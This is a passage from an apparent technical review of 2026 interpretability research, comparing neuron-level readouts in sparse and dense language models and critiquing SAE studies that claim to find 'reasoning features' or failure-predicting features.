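Keeping 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts means keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, 40 times as many as in the Sparse Transformer. This figure leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token and which Goodfire left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. When all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

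The same post extends the measurement to 23 open models, 17 of them dense. For each one, inneratom-ai found how many of the strongest neurons the model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
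| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In every family, larger models need more neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the model's total. The share falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Larger models are therefore sparser by share, but anyone reading through the list has more neurons to read.

If 14,000 neurons are 37.9% of the total, the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons, nearly the same as the Sparse Transformer's 40,960. Its readout for one token would have 14,000 entries, compared with at most 40 for the Sparse Transformer. Training accounts for some of this difference, because the Sparse Transformer was trained to predict with few neurons and Gemma was not. The ranking may also contribute, because it orders neurons by activation alone and so can keep a strongly active neuron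 with a short value vector while discarding a weakly active one with a long value vector.

The router is another reason to doubt the results from mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons look selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai observed this only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the text beforehand. No one has run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

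### Circuits for a single contrast

Researchers can get much shorter lists by asking only which neurons matter for one specific choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent".

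They ranked neurons with a method called RelP. It holds the nonlinear parts of the calculation fixed, such as the attention weights, so that a single backward pass gives each neuron's effect on the difference between the two logits. A neuron's score is this effect times the change in its activation between the two sentences. Suppose a neuron has activation 0.5 after "parents" and 0.1 after "parent", and each unit of activation adds 2 to the difference. Its score is then $(0.5 - 0.1) \times 2 = 0.8$.

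About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness when the removed neurons were frozen at their average activations. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 for each token of the sentence. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers compared them with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are also the coordinates of the residual stream. With an older ranking method, circuits of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of neurons. This fits the argument that the nonlinearity gives single neurons a special status that single coordinates of the stream lack.

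The count of 200 neurons here is compatible with the tens of thousands in inneratom-ai's measurements because the sentences in each agreement task share a template. Freezing a neuron at its average preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. The number of connections is much less manageable. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the circuit needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

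A second task required two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify Texas and then Austin. The researchers traced 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

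This is good evidence that some dense neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. But the hand-picked neurons were only 9% of those traced for the Dallas question, and the choice favoured neurons with good descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

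### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have a single effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one late-layer neuron raises the probability of "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Examining only the texts that activate this neuron would suggest that it mixes computer security with the Bible, and would not reveal the shared effect.

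The example comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study in Anthropic's fellowship programme. An existing automated description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so the relevant direction is the opposite of its value vector. A researcher who looked only at the tokens that best match the value vector would miss this.

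To interpret outputs, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Researchers make a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and calculate how the final vector responds. Averaging these responses over many tokens of text gives a matrix $J_\ell$. A neuron's value vector $v$ then gives each vocabulary token $t$, with output vector $o_t$, the score

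$$o_t \cdot (J_\ell\, v), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

In a two-dimensional stream where the output vector of "run" is $(1, 0)$ and that of "eat" is $(0, 1)$, a direct comparison suggests that a neuron with the value vector $(1, 0)$ promotes "run". But if later layers typically turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0.2, 0.9)$, the J-lens gives "run" a score of 0.2 and "eat" a score of 0.9. The J-lens thus addresses a weakness of the direct comparison, which ignores later layers and works badly for early neurons. The output labels on the Sparse Transformer's dashboards come from the direct comparison.

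Its main drawback is the averaging. Later layers respond differently in different contexts, and Transformer Circuits Thread reports that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and learns to combine the matrices, mostly by discarding the bad clusters.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts are harder to assign to single neurons because researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

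A neuron can pass the test without being monosemantic in the usual sense. The neuron for "John" passes even though a list of its activating texts would look incoherent, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that the other 99% of neurons are monosemantic. The lens also translates everything into vocabulary tokens, so it could miss a signal that a later layer uses but that corresponds to no word, such as how deeply a list is nested. The result is still relevant to the distillation experiment. If neuron 310 promotes body parts, verbs and time expressions together, it fails this test, and such neurons appear to be rare in Llama.

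Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons as detectors of harmful text in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their descriptions, their J-lens readouts and the texts that activated them most strongly. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are consistent with the "John" case, where the neuron's effect is clearer than the set of texts that activate it.

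### Why the two sides disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things.

| Model | Evidence about the neuron | Activations that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense copy of a Sparse Transformer layer | Original neurons that fire with it | All | About 150 originals for 80% of the mass |
| Dense five-layer story model with equal loss | Text that activates it | All, sampled by strength | AutoInterp score of 0.605 |
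| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its role in circuits and the text that activates it | Mainly strong ones | 95% detection accuracy against random text |
| Open models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | What it adds to the stream | A sample of cases | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer |

Some of the conflict is over what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 position paper, lists several criteria that researchers use for the term, including coherent inputs, a short description and a single causal role. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another, and in a readout the criteria lead to different labels. "Adds 'John'" is a correct label for the neuron in Llama, but a reader can't tell from it whether the text is about passwords or the Gospels.

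The treatment of weak activations could explain much of the numerical gap. In the earlier example of a neuron whose description fits only the strongest tenth of its firings, the AutoInterp score was still 0.76. The weak firings in that example had a tenth of the peak strength. At three tenths, they would supply 73% of the active passages in the test, and the score would fall to about 0.64, in the same range as the dense models' 0.605 and 0.667. A low score could therefore come from neurons whose strong firings are clear or from neurons like number 310, and the published averages can't show which.

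Goodfire's 95% looks better than it is because the descriptions were tested against random passages. Such passages seldom mention Colorado, so the description "Colorado" will easily pass, even if it is imprecise. Passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains would be a better test of its precision. But this doesn't explain why the small dense models did badly, because the passages that didn't activate their neurons do not seem to have been closely related to the descriptions either. Apart from weak activations, a likelier cause is that GPT-4o-mini described these models' neurons after reading a few passages, whereas Goodfire used agents that ran experiments on each neuron.

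Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so it needs compression more. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The student's error of 0.078 is an example of this drawback, although a student with no mixing at all might have done worse. If Linsefors is right, neurons can be readable even though the vectors passing between layers are not, but the problem of interference weights remains.

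### What carries over to small models

Large models could have clearer neurons because they have more of them. Cammarata's image networks are evidence against this, since the small ones had broad neurons rather than mixed ones, but nobody has shown the same for language models. Results from small language models are discouraging so far. Besides the low AutoInterp scores, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for hardly any single weights in Pythia-70M. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Tools and models have both changed since then, so the contrast with Qwen3-32B doesn't show whether the tools or the models made the difference. In a Transformer Circuits Thread study of interference weights in another one-layer model, published in August 2026, the researchers still assumed that neurons are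 polysemantic.

The methods transfer easily to ordinary dense models, since the J-lens needs only a model's weights and some text, and RelP can rank neurons by their effect in a model of any size. The finding that weak activations hardly matter transfers less well. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep more than a third of its neurons on each token, so a readout limited to the strongest 3% would leave out much of what the model uses. Even this model, with 270 million parameters, is more than ten times the size of the Sparse Transformer.

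Nobody has applied the 2026 methods to a small dense language model and a transparent one trained on the same text. The released story models would make this easy. An agent could describe neurons from the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer and from the Sparse Transformer. The descriptions could be scored separately on strong and weak firings, using near misses as the text where the neuron doesn't fire. The J-lens could show how often a neuron's value vector promotes unrelated words, as neuron 310's seems to do. Checkpoints from each tenth of training would show whether a neuron's patterns grew out of one another, as recursive generalization predicts, or appeared independently. If the dense neurons were clear only when they fired strongly, zeroing their weak firings would show how much of the model's prediction such a readout misses.

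## What a readout says about the model's reasoning

Suppose the readouts for the sentence about Jack include a neuron labelled "a character is hungry", and the model predicts "eat". The conclusion that the model reasoned from Jack's hunger to what he was looking for rests on four increasingly strong claims: the pattern is present in the text, the model represents it, the model uses it for this prediction, and the model carries out a reasoning step with it. Each claim needs its own test, because a weaker one can be true when a stronger one is false.

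### Four claims about the hunger neuron

| Claim | What it means for the hunger neuron | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is present in the text | Jack is hungry in this sentence | Read the text, and check how often the label is right when the neuron fires |
| The model represents the pattern | The neuron follows hunger, however a story expresses it | Try paraphrases and near misses, and compare with an untrained network |
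| The model uses it for this prediction | Without the neuron's activity, "eat" would be less likely here | Change the activation on this prompt, within its normal range |
| The model carries out a reasoning step with it | The model combines Jack's hunger with what Jack is doing | Swap in a different state and predict the new answer in advance |

A readout adds little to the claim that the pattern is present, because anyone can read the sentence and see that Jack is hungry.

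The claim that the model represents hunger is harder to assess, partly because "represent" has several meanings. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use that information. A rat's brain may hold the texture of a maze wall in a usable format even though that information doesn't help the rat find food.

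The Sparse Transformer represents hunger in the weakest sense before its first layer runs, because the embedding of "hungry" differs from every other embedding. Labeling the neuron as representing hunger is a stronger claim. If the label is right, the neuron should fire when a boy's tummy rumbles because he missed lunch, but not when a girl is "hungry for adventure". If it does the opposite, its label should be "the word 'hungry'".

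Ordinary stories may not be enough to tell such labels apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that researchers can't separate two concepts that always vary together in their data. In children's stories, hungry characters usually go on to eat, so a neuron for hunger and a neuron for food that is about to appear would have similar dashboards. A researcher would have to write unusual stories to distinguish them.

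Some philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about a feature, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the feature. To test the third, a researcher could switch on the hunger neuron in a sentence about a tired Jack and check whether the model continues as if he were hungry. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. The experiment is useful either way because it tests whether switching on the neuron is enough to change the prediction.

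### From use to a reasoning step

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is about association, such as whether a neuron tends to fire on text about hunger. The middle rung is about intervention, such as whether changing the neuron changes the output on average. The top rung is about a single case, such as whether the model would still have predicted "eat" in this sentence if the neuron had been inactive. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one, so even a high AutoInterp score supports only a claim about association.

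A researcher can directly test whether a model used a particular neuron for a prediction by running the same prompt again with that neuron's activation changed. The result may not hold for other prompts, or for a different way of changing the neuron.

A model can use a neuron to predict "eat" without reasoning about who is hungry. The neuron might simply make "eat" more likely everywhere in a story, much as "Barack" makes "Obama" more likely. A better test is a story in which Jack is hungry, Lily is sleepy, and the last words are "Lily looked for somewhere to". If the model keeps track of who is hungry, it should predict "sleep", and removing the neuron for Jack's hunger should make little difference to that prediction.

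Swapping an intermediate result is a more general test. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tries this on a model that works through steps in hidden vectors instead of written words. The researchers paired prompts that shared their last input but had different intermediate results, and therefore different answers. They replaced the first prompt's vector at one position with the second prompt's. At the marker that opens the hidden steps, the swap changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and produced exactly the second prompt's answer in 90.1%. The rate of exact matches was 71.5% at the second hidden step and 0.5% by the fifth. The intermediate result evidently affected the answer through the early positions and not the late ones.

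Because the prompts shared their last input, the swap might have transferred a finished answer. For example, "Add 2 and 3, then double" has the intermediate result 5 and the answer 10, while "Add 4 and 3, then double" has the intermediate result 7 and the answer 14. If the swap turns 10 into 14, the vector may have carried the 7, which the model then doubled, or it may already have carried the 14. If the second prompt ends in "then triple" instead, its answer is 21. If the swap still produces 14, the model must have doubled the 7, because 14 is not the answer to either prompt.

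In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they suppressed the neurons for Texas and the model named other states' capitals. But they rescaled activations instead of copying in those for a particular state, so they had no specific capital to predict. Copying in activations from a question about Oakland should make the model answer Sacramento.

Korznikov and colleagues' edit to the hunger neuron has the same limitation, because it made a mixture of unrelated verbs more likely. If the model has a neuron for thirst, replacing the hunger neuron's activity with that neuron's activity would allow a definite prediction, "drink".

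### Picking "reasoning features" by contrast

Many researchers look for units that are active while a model reasons, and such units are easy to find. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B, a small model, writes out its thinking before it answers and often uses words such as "okay", "alright" and "wait" in that text. In an exploratory test with 32 solutions to school mathematics problems, one SAE unit was among the most active in 28 of them, and it fired on words of this kind. The unit might be part of the model's reasoning process, or it might only detect the words.

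Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested claims of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using SAEs for six language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They compared reasoning text with ordinary web text. The reasoning text came from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out thinking. They took 1,000 texts from each source and cut each to 64 tokens.

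For each SAE unit, they recorded the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

If a unit's peak averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both, then $d = 0.8$, which by convention is a large difference. The 100 units with the highest values in each setting were the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

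Selecting units by their peak activation may favour those that detect single words, because a unit that activates strongly on the word "wait" can easily outrank one that stays moderately active throughout a derivation. Units that detect single words are also the most likely to fail the tests that follow.

Ma and colleagues call a candidate a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

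- **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it doesn't activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

The contrast checks only the first criterion.

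The candidates also depended heavily on which collection was used. For the same model and layer, the top 100 units from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 units in common, although units for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

### Inserting a few words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues inserted the words most associated with each candidate into web text. Some of their eight methods put three of the words at the start, spread them through the text or replaced random words with them. Others inserted short phrases or kept some of the words' usual context. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each candidate by the method that raised its activation most.

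| Rise in activation | Classification | Share of candidates in the 14 main settings |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ of at least 0.8 | Token-driven | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent | 10–55% |

The first three groups together made up 45% to 90% of the candidates in 14 of the 22 settings Ma and colleagues tested, and 43% to 96% across all 22.

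The headline range includes small effects. Counting only medium and large effects lowers the share in the main settings to between 29% and 75%. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the models, only one or two candidates in 100 showed a large effect. Choosing the best of eight methods did little to inflate these numbers, because with 500 texts on each side, a useless method would reach $d = 0.2$ by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts.

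A rise in activation also doesn't mean that the inserted words reproduced the full response to reasoning. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the median activation was 26 on web text, 69 with inserted words and 144 on real reasoning text, so by this measure the words closed only about a third of the gap. Ma and colleagues report that the words brought this layer's activations level with those on reasoning text, which is true of the means (417, 550 and 558), but a few very large values dominate those means. This layer also had the largest share of context-dependent candidates.

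Of the units that failed, the weakly token-driven ones have the least convincing evidence against them. Such a unit could respond a little to "therefore" and much more to an actual argument. Ma and colleagues did not run the next test on these units, so the only evidence against them is one small effect.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent candidates went on to a second test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, received the words and texts that activated each candidate most. It proposed an explanation of what the unit detects and then wrote two kinds of counterexamples. A false positive is a text that contains no reasoning but activates the unit to more than half its highest value on reasoning text. A false negative is a paraphrase of real reasoning on which the unit stays below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and it then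 classified the unit using all the evidence.

None of the 248 units in the main experiments was classified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor were any of a further 126 in the other settings. Many units responded to a style of writing. One fired on instructions that used "to", "first" and "must", including directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. Another fired on words such as "separately" and "individually", in text about both arithmetic and wrapping plates.

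The paraphrases for a third unit are good evidence that it does not represent reasoning. The unit was active on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem in which Jane has seven stickers and gives four away. It was inactive on a version that kept the numbers and the subtraction but dropped phrases such as "I need to". A feature for the reasoning itself should have been active on both versions.

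Other counterexamples are less clear-cut. One paraphrase of a passage on multiplication says that shortcuts make calculations easier but contains no calculation, so a unit that tracks calculation should not activate on it. One false positive is a plan for packing china that lists steps towards a goal, which some people would call reasoning. The final classification also relied on Gemini's judgement, since a few units reached the limit of ten rounds without the full set of counterexamples.

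Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the top candidate units in Gemma 3 12B while it answered test questions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Their abstract calls the changes minimal, but two of these drops are large. Even so, the drops don't show that the units carry out reasoning. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and at 13.6% the model probably often failed to give a usable answer at all. Adding a random direction of the same size would show whether these particular units mattered.

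The study is strong evidence that contrasting reasoning with other text is a poor way to identify reasoning features, but it isn't evidence that SAEs can't represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a unit might mix a verbal cue with part of a computation, and that a computation might be spread over many units. The 64-token texts also limit the study, because they leave little room for a model to return to an earlier step and correct it.

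### Why a sparse code may keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect cue detectors. In their simplified model, an activation vector on reasoning text has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that recurs in all reasoning text, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It varies randomly and is spread evenly over $n$ other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets the scale of the varying part.

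The SAE has one unit for each direction, so it could reproduce $h$ perfectly. But it pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of its activations. The best solution under this penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The theorem says that the expected share of the varied part that survives, measured by squared length, is at most

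$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With a penalty of half the signal scale, $\lambda = 0.5\,b$, every coordinate loses $0.25\,b$. The total size of the varied part does not depend on $n$, so each coordinate gets smaller as the number of directions grows.

| Directions $n$ | Typical size of a coordinate | Upper bound on the surviving share | Exact share |
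|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.25\,b$ | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 144 | $0.083\,b$ | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

With 16 directions, a typical coordinate is just at the threshold. With 144, a coordinate must be three times its typical size to survive. The exact shares, computed from a formula in the proof, show that the bound is loose. A cue of strength $a = b$ loses only a quarter of its strength, and so keeps 56% of its squared length, however many directions the rest occupies.

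The theorem assumes that varied content is evenly spread random noise, which no sparse code can compress. Real reasoning may have more structure. If a subtraction always activated one direction and a comparison another, each would be as easy to keep as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which don't test it directly. The Gemma 3 SAEs in the main experiments also limited the number of active units, whereas the theorem is about a penalty on the total size of the units' activations.

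A second version of the theorem covers TopK. It limits the surviving share to

$$\frac{K}{n}\left(2\ln(2n) + 2\right)$$

This is 0.45 for $K = 8$ and $n = 255$, the largest number of directions that the Sparse Transformer's residual stream could have besides the cue. The theorem doesn't apply directly to that model, because the model's MLP computes something new from its input instead of reconstructing it. Even if the theorem did apply, almost half of the varied content could still get through.

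Nobody appears to have run tests like these on a transparent network. The Sparse Transformer's readout is short enough that a researcher could examine every active neuron without using a contrast to choose candidates, but the labels would still need the same tests.

### Good reasoning or a complete answer

A related approach compares successful reasoning with unsuccessful reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took solutions that other models had written during reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt a numerical reward. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. After they selected the units that differed most between the two groups, the groups formed clearly separate clusters.

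Much simpler methods could also tell good solutions from bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Three signs of completeness scored 0.70: length, whether the thinking section had ended, and whether the final answer was boxed. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones.

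Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the units mostly track whether a solution is complete. But when they removed the formatting and answer cues from the text, the word-based classifier still scored 0.83, so other differences in wording must separate the groups too. Either way, the clusters don't show that the SAE detected reasoning quality. An SAE trained on general text did not separate the groups at all, which suggests that the clusters came from fitting the SAE to these particular solutions.

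### A feature that predicts failure without causing it

If active features reveal how a model reaches an answer, they might also show when it is about to fail. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that signal failure in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They used the indirect-object task, in which the model should name the person who receives something. The model gave the right name on 239 of 300 prompts and failed on the other 61.

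An SAE for the input to layer 8 had 24,576 features, and 146 of them differed significantly between failures and successes. One that stood out had an average activation of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes (Cohen's d = 2.93). Its Neuronpedia label was about cryptographic keys.

The prompts had nothing to do with cryptography, but in 45 of them the object that changed hands was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of these, or 93%, and on only 19 of the other 255. It was natural to suspect that the model confused door keys with cryptographic ones and that this disrupted its answer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested that explanation in three ways:

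- They removed the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. The number of correct answers went from three to two, when it should have risen sharply.
- They trained a classifier to predict failure from the 768 raw coordinates of the residual stream. Its AUC was 0.929, practically the same as the 0.927 for the 100 best SAE features.
- They generated the prompts again with different random seeds. The model failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys in all five runs, but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one.

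The feature alone had an AUC of 0.839. That is almost exactly what someone would get by looking for the word "keys" in the prompt. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it leaves alone:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{42}{61} + \frac{236}{239}\right) \approx 0.838$$

The feature is evidence that a pattern is present in the text, even though its label names the wrong sense of the word. It isn't evidence that the model uses the feature when it fails. The ablation doesn't rule out that several features share the effect or that the damage occurs before layer 8.

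It isn't even clear that the model confused the two people, because the scoring counted any word other than the expected name as a failure. A sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the owner" would have counted as one. Without the prompts about keys, only five features still differed significantly, and none of them clearly explained the remaining 19 failures. The audit covers one layer of one small model on one task, but its three checks take little compute, and the whole project ran on a laptop.

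### What a five-layer story model can show

Korznikov and colleagues accept that their model is poorly suited to studying advanced reasoning. They think a model of this size cannot represent features for long-range dependencies, abstract reasoning or world knowledge. The setup also suggests that advanced reasoning is unlikely, since passages are at most 256 tokens long and the model has only five layers in which one result can build on another.

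This is an inference from the model's size and training more than a measured result. The 20 neurons on the published dashboards are too few to rule out rare, more abstract features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training a larger Sparse Transformer, and their formula for width and sparsity makes that look feasible, but the formula predicts only the loss. A larger model might develop abstract features and still spread them over many neurons, as Ma and colleagues consider possible for the models they studied.

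A few neurons can still explain a single prediction, so the small model's readouts are useful despite their limits. Of the 16 published circuits, each with 20 neurons, 14 reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16. Ten circuits met both conditions, including those for "eat", "hug" and "better". In those ten cases, the results are direct evidence that the model uses the neurons, which a contrast or a label can't provide.

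But the 16 prompts don't require much reasoning. In most of them, one or two words are enough to suggest the answer, as when a pirate looks at a map "to find the hidden" treasure. None has a second character whose needs would lead to a different answer, so a circuit could pass both tests by linking "hungry" with "eat".

The sentences about hungry Jack and sleepy Lily would be a fairer test. The model would first have to complete them correctly, including when the two characters trade places, because otherwise there is no reasoning step to explain. If it succeeded, swapping the neurons for hunger and sleepiness should swap the predictions. Attention would probably do much of the linking between each state and the right character. The readout leaves attention out, so a full explanation would also have to trace the attention heads.
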